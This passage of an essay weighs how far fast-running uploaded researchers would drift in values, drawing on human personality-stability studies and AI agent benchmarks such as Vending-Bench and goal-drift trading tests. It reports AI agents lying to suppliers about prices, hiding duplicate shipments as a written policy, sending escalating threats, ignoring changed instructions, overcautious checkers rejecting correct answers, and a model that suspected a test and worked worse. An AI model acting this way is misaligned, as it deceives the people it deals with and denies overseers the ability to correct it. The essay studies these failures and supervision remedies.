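measured correlation after t years = reliability × (yearly stability)^t

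Measurements at two different intervals are enough to work out both unknowns. In the 1930s, the psychologist Lowell Kelly gave engaged couples a test of six values and tested them again about twenty years later. The table compares his results with correlations over one year. The last two columns are corrected for measurement error, and the fifty-year figures assume the yearly rate stays constant.

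| Value | Measured, 1 year | Measured, 20 years | Corrected, 10 years | Corrected, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Theoretical (interest in truth) | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Social (love of other people) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

Love of other people was the least stable of the six values, and the upload proposal depends on it as much as on an interest in truth. But Kelly's couples were an unusual sample and lived through the Second World War between the two tests, so the exact figures may not apply to other people.

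### From fifty years to a thousand

For personality traits, Replication Index puts the yearly stability at about 0.98 once measurement error is removed. What happens over longer periods depends on whether all of a person's character can change, given enough time, or only part of it. If all of it can, the correlation after t years is

0.98^t

Suppose instead that 60 per cent of the variation between people comes from a fixed core, and the rest fades by 5 per cent a year. The correlation is then

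0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95^t

Both formulas give 0.98 after one year, and they stay close together for a decade.

| Subjective time | Calendar time at k = 1,000 | No fixed core | 60% fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 hours | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10 years | 3.7 days | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 50 years | 18 days | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 200 years | 73 days | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 years | 1 year | 0.00 | 0.60 |

If a person's old and new scores correlate at r, the typical gap between them is √(1 − r) times the typical gap between two strangers' scores, ignoring any average change. After fifty years without a core, the researcher is 80 per cent as different from their earlier self as from a stranger. With the core, the figure is 61 per cent and never rises much further. After a thousand years without a core, the earlier self is no better a guide to the researcher than a stranger would be.

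Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, show that three rounds of testing can reveal whether people have a lasting core, but two cannot. Without a core, the correlation between the first and third tests should equal the product of the correlations over the two shorter intervals. One study tested students at the start of college, at the end of college and at age 40. The correlations over the two intervals were 0.68 and 0.62, so the no-core model predicts a correlation of 0.42 over the whole period. The actual correlation was 0.55, so something about these people had lasted that the model leaves out.

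Fraley and Roberts found the same pattern in pooled data on neuroticism, the tendency to feel worried, sad or angry. Correlations with scores in early childhood fell quickly and then levelled off instead of continuing towards zero. A model with a constant factor fitted better than one without it, but the data stopped at age 30.

*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019), the best study of a longer period, compared how 1,795 Americans described their own personalities in high school and fifty years later. After correction for measurement error, the correlation averaged 0.31. That is well below what a 60 per cent core would give, but the participants were teenagers at the start, and personality is much less settled at 16 than at 35. Depending on the trait, between 20 and 60 per cent of people had changed by more than measurement error could explain.

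An even longer study found little evidence of stability. In 1950, teachers rated 1,208 Scottish children, aged about 14, on six characteristics such as perseverance and stability of moods. For *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) traced as many of them as they could, and 174 agreed to rate themselves and be rated by someone who knew them well. None of the six characteristics showed a significant positive correlation over the 63 years. Using a more complex model that allowed for differences between raters, they found some continuity in stability of moods (0.26) and possibly in conscientiousness (0.22).

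Damian and colleagues object that Harris and colleagues compared ratings made by different people in different years, and that each rating used only one question. The objection is strong because even at 77, people's ratings of themselves correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with the ratings that friends and relatives gave at the same time. Using different raters would therefore have produced a low correlation between the years even if nobody had changed.

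The data suggest that part of the variation between people is fixed, but the size of that part is uncertain. Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, modelled correlations from many studies and estimated the stable part at over half of the variation, rising to 80 per cent for the oldest people. Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) argues that this is too high, because correlations in a large American panel keep falling between ten and twenty years, when under the model they should already have levelled off. A stable part of 60 per cent is plausible for an adult. The longest study covers 63 years, which a mind at k = 1,000 would live through in 23 days, so any figure beyond that is an extrapolation.

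Average change is even harder to extrapolate. The traits that Damian and colleagues measured moved by half a standard deviation on average over the fifty years, mostly towards greater maturity. At that rate, they would move ten standard deviations in a thousand years, making the researcher more conscientious than anyone who has ever lived. The change would presumably level off long before that, but nobody has observed where it levels off.

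### How values change in adults

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 people in New Zealand aged 25 to 75 for three years and found that their value priorities were highly stable. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) measured the values of 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The correlations for ten values averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four, so values seem to become more stable during early adulthood.

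People's values kept changing up to the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth, in two German panels analyzed by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* One panel followed peace activists for 18 years, and the other followed the general population for 26. As people got older, they cared more about the welfare of others and about order and tradition, and less about status and success.

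The Mars crews' concern for the people around them fell during isolation, but these Germans' concern for others grew with age. A fast team would experience both the isolation and the years, and it's unclear which would have more effect on its members' concern for others.

Most changes in adults' opinions are modest. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) analysed 428 measures of attitudes and values from six long-running panels in five countries. It found that people did change in lasting ways, but by little compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reached a similar result with 609 survey questions, and found that change was less common among American college graduates than among people without a degree. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel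 Data* examined 183 attitudes and behaviours, and found that the idea that people have settled dispositions fitted the data somewhat better than the idea that they keep revising their views.

Over a few decades, then, whom an operator uploads probably matters more than how much that person changes afterward. This may not hold over centuries, which no panel study has covered.

It is also unclear how much of this change would carry over to an emulation. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year Dutch study, repeats the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of what changes adults' values: social events such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. A researcher at k = 1,000 would see only 18 days of outside news in fifty subjective years. The emulation need not decline physically and might never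 marry or have children, so human panels could overstate the drift. But becoming an upload is a larger life event than any on the list, and even with few outside influences, colleagues and the researcher's own arguments would have decades to change the researcher's values.

The fixed core might not carry over either. Fraley and Roberts suggest that it comes from genes, stable surroundings, or both. An upload would lose its old surroundings. Genes affect an adult brain partly through slow chemical processes, and Dalrymple's plan would leave out most of these. If those processes are what keep returning people to their usual selves, the upload could drift further than any human has.

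### Predicting one's own change

People are bad at predicting how they will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published six studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, some participants rated how important ten values were to them now and how important they had been ten years earlier. Others predicted how they would rate the values in ten years. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. For example, 25-year-olds expected their values to change less over the next decade than 35-year-olds said theirs had over the last.

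The same was true of tastes. Participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the "end of history illusion", because people seem to believe they have just finished changing.

One weakness is that people may remember their past selves as more different than they were. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality against an American panel that had tested the same people about ten years apart. The remembered changes were close to the measured ones, and the predicted changes were too small. The researchers had no such check for values, so exaggerated memories could explain part of the gap between remembered and predicted changes in values.

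Critics also point out that a sensible forecast can look like an illusion. Suppose half of all people will come to value tradition one point more and the other half one point less, and nobody knows which half they are in. Everyone's best guess is that their rating will stay the same, yet every rating changes by a point. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking other participants how much they would change overall, and these participants still predicted less change than people reported. This result makes the illusion likely, though its size for values remains doubtful.

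This evidence bears on the claim, made in the forum exchange about uploads, that people usually endorse how their values change. People who did not expect a change cannot have approved it beforehand. They might have approved if someone had explained it, since nobody can foresee every good argument they will hear. But one explanation Quoidbach and colleagues offer for the illusion is that people like their present values and find the thought of losing them unpleasant. If so, people when younger would resist some of the changes they are content with later.

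People tend to become more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable as they age, and when psychologists ask students how they would like to change, most want to move in those directions. A 28-year-old peace activist would probably also be glad to hear that they will care more about other people at 46, but may be less pleased that they will care more about order and tradition. On this evidence, people would endorse many of their changes in advance but not all of them, which is weak assurance for a mind that will live through centuries.

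A volunteer's promise before the scan to keep caring about the project is also weak evidence, even if it is sincere. The volunteer is making the kind of forecast that people get wrong, and for a much longer period than the ten years in these studies.

### Scientists over a career

Research judgment might improve with experience or fade with age. In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tested this using the publication records of 2,887 physicists whose careers had lasted at least twenty years, and then those of scientists in other fields. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years.

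A scientist's most cited paper turned out to be equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Someone who writes 100 papers is as likely to have their greatest success with the 90th as with the 10th. Scientists do tend to have their greatest success in the earlier part of a career, but Sinatra and colleagues traced this to how many papers they write at each stage. They proposed that

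impact of a paper = Q × p

The model combines Q, a scientist's ability to turn an idea into a paper that others cite, with p, the luck that differs from paper to paper. It fitted the records well with each scientist's Q held constant throughout a career.

Scientists' judgment does not seem to decline over a normal career, but decades of practice do not seem to improve it either. A fast researcher would therefore benefit from extra time by making more attempts. If each paper has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a breakthrough, a scientist who writes 100 papers has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one, and a scientist who writes 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance.

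Other people's citations identify the breakthrough in these data. A fast team would have to recognise its own breakthrough, which means picking the one right answer out of a thousand plausible papers. According to the hundred-years objection, the team lacks that skill.

There are other reasons to be careful with the result. Scientists who lost their judgment early may have stopped publishing and dropped out of the sample. A senior scientist's later papers also depend heavily on students, who bring new methods and are less attached to the old ones. Citations depend partly on fame, which grows with age and could hide some decline. And the records cover only published work, so they don't show how long anyone stuck with a failing approach before giving it up.

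### What happens when a star dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in a 2019 paper, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research, and compared the small fields those scientists had worked in with similar fields whose stars were still alive.

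After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more on average. Many of them were new to the field. Their papers drew on different earlier work, and they were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Few of the stars could have kept rivals out by controlling journals or grants. Outsiders seem to have chosen to stay away, perhaps because they did not expect to succeed in a field that a respected person had shaped. They were also slower to enter fields where the star's collaborators formed a close-knit group. An eminent scientist can therefore hold back new ideas while behaving well and still doing good work, which would fit a constant Q.

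A fast team would keep its star researchers for as long as the computer ran. Its operator could imitate a star's death by pausing the leading researcher while the others worked for five subjective years, which would take less than two calendar days. But Azoulay and colleagues found that after stars in the life sciences died, the new ideas came from outsiders, and in a closed team everyone is a collaborator. If their results carried over, pausing the star would slow the others down and bring in nobody new.

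So the team would need newcomers for their ideas as well as their company, though fewer than it would need to match the space station. A university department with 40 members and 40-year careers replaces one member a year. To match that rate, a team of the same size running at k = 1,000 would have to take in a new researcher about every nine hours.

Scanning so many people would be too expensive, but the operator could scan a reserve of researchers at the start, keep them paused and wake one every few subjective years. They would arrive without the team's habits and with no stake in its past decisions. Scientists from other fields would be the best choice, since the successful outsiders drew on different work. However, the reserves would all come from the same calendar month. In ordinary science, newcomers also bring discoveries made elsewhere since the last ones arrived, but here the rest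 of the world would have had only a few hours to make any.

The team would also have to listen to the newcomers. They would be joining people who had worked together for decades, the kind of close-knit group that outsiders avoided. The operator might do better to let a few newcomers start a separate team and then compare the two teams' conclusions.

### Do minds become inflexible?

Hanson's claim that emulations become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries rests on an analogy with other complex systems, such as software, which gets harder to change as programmers build more on top of it. He expects most emulations to work near the age at which productivity peaks, which he puts at 50 subjective years or more. An emulation past its peak could retire cheaply by running very slowly.

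The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a timescale. "A few centuries" is several times longer than any human career, and the people with the longest careers also have ageing brains, so an emulation would share only some of their problems.

As people age, their neurons shrink and lose connections, their blood vessels stiffen, and their thinking slows from early adulthood onwards. An emulation need not change in these ways, because a program does not wear out unless somebody models the wear. A researcher scanned at 35 could keep a 35-year-old's speed of thought for a thousand subjective years. An emulation may also avoid some of the personality changes of late life, if those come from failing health.

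Habits are different, because the emulation forms them by learning, and it must learn to do research. They can also make people inflexible long before ageing does. In a classic 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins had people solve several puzzles about measuring water with jars, all by the same roundabout method. After only those few puzzles, too short a time for their brains to age noticeably, many of them kept using this method on later puzzles that had a much simpler solution.

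Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet found the same effect in chess players in 2008. They set up positions with a well-known winning method and a shorter, less familiar one. Experts who noticed the familiar method often missed the shorter one, and did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker normally would. Eye tracking showed that players who said they were looking for a better method kept looking at the squares that mattered for their first idea.

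However, the strongest players were the least affected. More experience can evidently make a person more flexible as well as less, perhaps because someone who knows many methods depends less on any one of them. That counts against a simple version of Hanson's claim, in which every added year makes a mind less flexible. A researcher's flexibility after two centuries would depend heavily on whether they had worked on many different problems or only one. Hanson suggests that very fast emulations might spend a subjective lifetime building a single software system, which seems likely to make them inflexible.

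Inflexibility does the most harm when the surroundings change. Hanson expects emulations slower than k = 1,000, but not faster ones, to see their jobs change before their careers end. The outside world would hardly change during a fast researcher's career, so old habits would keep working for routine tasks such as checking code. They are less reliable in research, where the next step may require giving up the idea that made the previous fifty years productive.

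In Hanson's economy, competition from younger emulations would expose older ones that had become less flexible. A single closed team has no younger competitors, so its members could all become less flexible together without anyone noticing. As with sleep loss, the operator could compare the old researcher with a saved copy, in this case by testing which one learns to solve a new kind of problem faster.

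If the old researcher did worse, engineers might try to restore flexibility by making the simulated synapses easier to change. But values may settle for the same reason habits do. People learn new skills most easily when they are young, which is also when their personalities and values are least stable. An edit that gave a 300-year-old researcher the learning ability of a 20-year-old could also make the researcher's values as changeable as a 20-year-old's.

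## AI agents that hold one goal through long runs

A language model's weights are fixed during a long run, so it can't become set in its ways as an ageing researcher might. If its behaviour changes, the cause must be the text it has read and written. Long runs therefore show how far a mind can drift without any change to its brain.

A long-horizon agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a program for buying shares, to work towards a goal over many steps with little or no human input. The text available to it when it produces each output, called its context, includes its earlier actions. Goal drift is the agent's gradual departure from the goal it received at the start.

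Agents are better evidence than people in two ways. They get through months' worth of text in hours, and researchers can measure how well they are pursuing their goal at every step, for example by counting the money in an account. Researchers who study human values rely on a questionnaire every few years.

### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders snacks and drinks by email, sets prices, and tells a helper program to fill the machine and collect the cash. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, weather, season and day of the week. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

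Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save older information in notes. Many of the tokens used must have come from rereading that history, since a thousand steps at 30,000 tokens each would use 30 million.

The simulated clock moves forward only when the agent acts, so the business keeps pace with it. The test therefore gives the agent a long run without the slow feedback that a researcher at k = 1,000 would face. The agent's speed isn't very high either. One person completed 67 simulated days of the same task in five hours. The model that got furthest, o3-mini, reached day 222, so it was at most about three times as fast.

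Each model had five runs, and the score was its net worth at the end:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person, one attempt | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

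On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made much more money than the human participant, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Only one person took part, and only once, so the comparison doesn't show how much people's results vary. That person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried.

### How the runs collapsed

Most collapses began with the same small mistake. When an agent placed an order, it received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. The helper program then reported that there was nothing to load. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for other explanations.

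In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced it was closing the business. When it was still charged a $2 fee, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, and it answered every further prompt by insisting the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a wholesaler of taking its money and sent daily demands, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In one run, o3-mini began describing its actions in words instead of calling its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

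Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It declared that the business had failed, and hundreds of messages later it started writing a story about an agent in its position. In the story, the agent noticed that a delivery email had arrived after its last attempt to fill the machine. Gemini then filled the machine and made some sales.

The timing of the agents' collapses doesn't fit the natural explanation that their memory filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its context filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the average date sales stopped and the average date the context filled was only 0.17. With only nine averages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7, so a real link can't be ruled out. But a full context stops growing, so its length can't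 explain a collapse seven weeks later. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

The text in the agent's context is a better explanation. Old text drops out as new text arrives, so a single mistake should disappear after a while. But an agent that writes about the failed delivery every day keeps the mistake in its context.

### The newest models

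Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, has since made a harder version of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*. The business runs for a full simulated year, suppliers may overcharge or close down, and customers may demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, which would take a person seven to eleven months to say without pausing. Few other tests are nearly as long. A conference slide described by AI Engineer (2026) lists Vending-Bench 2 at 2,000 turns and the other tests at 175 or fewer.

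GPT-6 Astra leads Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515 in the bank at the end of the year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the 2025 test, every model used its tools less as the run went on, but the best models now use them at a steady rate all year.

These agents are still far from running the business well. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. An agent can evidently keep a goal for a year and still pursue it with mediocre judgment.

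Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in a test of running a vending machine. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a set-up. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. The report doesn't show that suspicion caused this caution. Hanson expects emulations that suspect they are in a simulation to act especially loyal, but this case suggests they might also become worse at their work.

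Andon Labs has also tried agents in the real world, where customers don't speed up to match them. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Although a model can do a great deal of planning in 77 hours, customers have very little time to find a new business.

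### Trading shares under pressure

An agent running a vending business can fail because it is bad at business, even if it never stops pursuing its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed a test that distinguishes lack of skill from loss of the goal. An agent manages an investment fund, and its instructions give it one goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it owns. Some of the available shares suit one goal and some suit the other, so every purchase shows which goal the agent is pursuing.

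The researchers measured drift by running the agent first without pressure and then under pressure. They recorded the share of its budget that went into the right companies each time, and subtracted the second share from the first. An agent that puts 80 per cent into the right companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

The pressure came from emails and news articles. An agent with the emissions goal might read that competitors were making more money, or that pensioners depended on the fund's returns. None of the messages told it to change its goal. Messages that appealed to helpfulness or avoiding harm worked better than blunt demands, probably because developers train models for both.

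Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal.

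In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after switching back, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it failed to sell a few of the shares it had bought earlier.

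The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying badly. A researcher might similarly put all new effort into the right problem but never shut down the old project.

At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. In the hardest condition, GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal or a mix of goals in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one. Asking the agents therefore worked better than asking people who were short on sleep.

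### Taking over another agent's record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave the profit goal to seven versions of five newer models, all from 2025. All seven stayed at or very near zero drift through 30 rounds of pressure. The older GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted again.

Each newer model then received the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and continued it for ten rounds. The record still began with the instruction to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason in writing before they act, usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it.

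The researchers ran the same kind of handover after a 32-round temporary phase. In another test, each model continued its own record after they replaced the goal in its instructions with the opposite goal.

| Model | Reliably recovers from GPT-4o mini's drift | Reliably recovers after a 32-round temporary goal | Follows the new goal when its own instructions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
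| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

After the temporary goal, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old shares, much as the older models had. The last column shows a different danger, an agent that continues as before when its instructions change. Such an agent may look steady, but nobody can correct it with new instructions.

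The effect depends on the task. In a second simulation, agents ordered the queue in a hospital emergency room. They had instructions to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to put the sickest first. When models continued from GPT-4o mini's record under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a fund.

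The hospital example also shows why goal drift isn't always a fault. Many people would think better of an agent that started treating the sickest patients first. The experiments measure whether an agent keeps its assignment, and an agent can abandon an assignment because it conflicts with values the agent still holds.

Inherited drift is a problem for plans to replace a tired or changed emulation with a fresh copy. The copy has to learn from its predecessor's notes, as the newer models did from GPT-4o mini's record. If those notes describe a project that has gone off course, the copy may drift too, even if it starts out rested and loyal. GPT-5.1's results suggest that some minds can read such a record and still correct the drift, so operators could test for this ability before relying on copies.

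### Why one departure leads to another

A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and its own past actions are part of the text it continues. If the record shows an agent buying oil shares, the most plausible next action is to buy more.

A made-up calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model's outputs reflect 99 per cent confidence that the agent in the text is careful about emissions, and 1 per cent that it only wants profit. Suppose a profit-seeking agent is also ten times as likely to buy oil shares. The probability that the agent is a profit-seeker rises to about 9 per cent after one such purchase, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. By then, the same unchanged model is continuing the text as a profit-seeker would.

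Arike and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from another, that drift comes from the distance between the instructions and the latest action. They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past actions with meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This supports the idea that agents copy the pattern of their past actions, but most of the correlations in that test were not statistically significant.

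Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found clearer evidence with a much simpler task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models needed no plan or outside knowledge, and nearly all of them got the first step right.

If the chance of getting a step right were always p, the number of steps a model could complete with a 50 per cent chance of no mistakes would be

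ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If its accuracy stays constant, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. But in this test, accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, the best model tested, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

To find out why, the researchers edited the models' past answers. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made next. Larger models handled a long history better but were no better at ignoring the errors in it.

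Whether such errors stay rare or take over depends on how strongly each one encourages the next. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of steps wrong with a clean record, and each percentage point of errors in its record adds b points to that rate. The error rate f then settles where

f = 0.01 + b × f

If b is 0.5, the error rate settles at 2 per cent, and if b is 0.9, it settles at 10 per cent. If b is 1 or more, errors multiply until nearly every step is wrong. Two agents that look equally careful at first could therefore end up very differently, as the five runs of a single model did in Vending-Bench.

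Thinking before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing a pattern. The set-up also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each step afresh. The result doesn't fully carry over to harder tasks, where some of Menon and colleagues' thinking models still inherited drift.

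### When summaries lose instructions

Long runs don't fit in a model's context, so many agents replace older text with a summary. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-horizon agents, that this lets a model with a short context do a long task but risks errors. A summary can keep the main goal but lose a condition attached to it. For example, "Pay suppliers by card, but ask before spending over $1,000" may become "pay suppliers by card", and the agent can't tell from the summary that a rule is missing.

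Menon and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed only in whether they explicitly said the agent had to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from inherited drift when the instructions included that statement, but struggled to recover when they didn't. A summary that dropped the statement would presumably do similar damage.

Small losses also add up. Suppose an agent writes 60 million tokens and summarises its work every 30,000, which makes 2,000 summaries. If each summary has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping a particular instruction, the instruction has a 14 per cent chance of surviving them all. Dalrymple's upload without memory would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it rewrote its notes every half-hour and lost a given instruction only once in a million rewrites, that instruction would have a 17 per cent chance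 of lasting a century.

Copying the original instructions word for word into every new context avoids this loss, but it doesn't protect what the agent learned later.

Saved notes also help only if the agent reads them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in Vending-Bench but never looked at them again.

### Changes in character

A model's manner can drift as well as its goal. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models' personalities shifted more over long conversations. They interpret the errors in their own task as a similar shift, towards the personality of someone who makes mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's manner shifted in a similar way in its emails to the wholesaler. Each demand was slightly more extreme than the last, and after 77 days the agent was threatening legal annihilation over $272.50 of stock.

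Bad behaviour late in a run isn't always drift, however. On day 200 of one run in Andon Labs' September 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its last distributor's prices were each about a fifth lower than what it had really paid. But in another run it gave a supplier false prices on day 6, so a long run wasn't necessary. Under their instructions, the agents would be judged only on their bank balance, and Opus 5.5 seems to have been willing to lie to increase it from the beginning.

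A long run can still turn a single act into a habit. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy. Any copy given those notes, including a new one, would find the policy whenever it read them.

These agents kept their goal but ignored honesty. An uploaded researcher could similarly remain devoted to a project for centuries and become ruthless about everything else. Measuring progress towards the goal wouldn't reveal the change. Andon Labs found the lies by comparing the agents' emails with the figures the agents could see.

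Better behaviour doesn't require a weaker goal, though. GPT-6 Astra made the most money of any model and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to state the goal more forcefully. Arike and colleagues added sentences telling the agent that the assigned goal was its only one and that it should completely ignore the other goal. This reduced drift significantly in all four models, for both goals, and nearly eliminated it when agents only had to resist pressure. It wasn't enough when agents had to return to the assigned goal after pursuing a temporary one, because the record was then full of actions that had been right for the temporary goal.

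Another approach is to have a second agent watch the first. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, built a supervising agent that quickly decides after each step whether to intervene. If it decides to, it reasons at greater length and writes a correction. To train it, they went back to points in earlier runs, tried several corrections at each, and rewarded those that led to better results than leaving the first agent alone.

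They tested it on agents that answered questions by searching for information. In a typical case of drift, an agent kept searching for details of a film after it had found the actress it needed. Across seven sets of questions, an untrained supervisor raised scores by 1.84 points and the trained one by 6.66, with fewer than one intervention per task. Intervening as often as possible raised the gain to 17.11 points.

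Supervision can also do harm. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor lowered the score, while the trained one raised it by 5.34 points. Shen and colleagues describe answer-checking agents that repeatedly reject correct answers because they prioritize avoiding doubt over finishing the task.

An emulation at k = 1,000 would need a supervisor that runs about as fast as it does, since a human would see only a tiny part of its work. These results suggest that such a supervisor could help without interrupting often. But the tasks were searches with a definite answer, so the supervisor could learn which corrections worked. A supervisor of conceptual research would rarely get such clear feedback.

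Ordinary code can also store the agent's plan and keep showing it to the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this in a puzzle game. The agent never abandoned its course with the stored plan, but did so at essentially every step without it. This contrast is less impressive than it sounds because, in the runs without the stored plan, the program still worked out the plan the full system would have chosen, hid it from the agent, and counted every failure to follow it as abandonment. Only two of those runs produced a usable score, and no agent in the project completed a level of any game.

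Resets remove the cause of the problem more directly. When Sinha and colleagues deleted the earlier turns from the history of models that didn't think before answering, errors led to fewer further errors. Telling the models to check their own answers helped less. Deleting history does little harm when a model needs only a running total, but a researcher would lose useful notes as well. The handover experiments show that replacing the agent while keeping its whole record can bring the drift back.

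### How far the comparison carries over to people

An agent's drift is easier to undo than a person's. If someone deletes the record, the model is exactly as it was before. A person who spends years on the wrong project changes in ways that deleting their notes would not undo, and so would an emulation that could learn. These experiments therefore don't test the value drift that learning would cause over decades, and they apply most directly to Dalrymple's upload without memory.

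Learning can also protect people. Sinha and colleagues note that humans usually get better at a repeated task, whereas their models got worse. A shop assistant who once looked for a delivery too early would check when the next one was due. An agent with fixed weights can learn this only from its context, where the record of the mistake can counteract the lesson.

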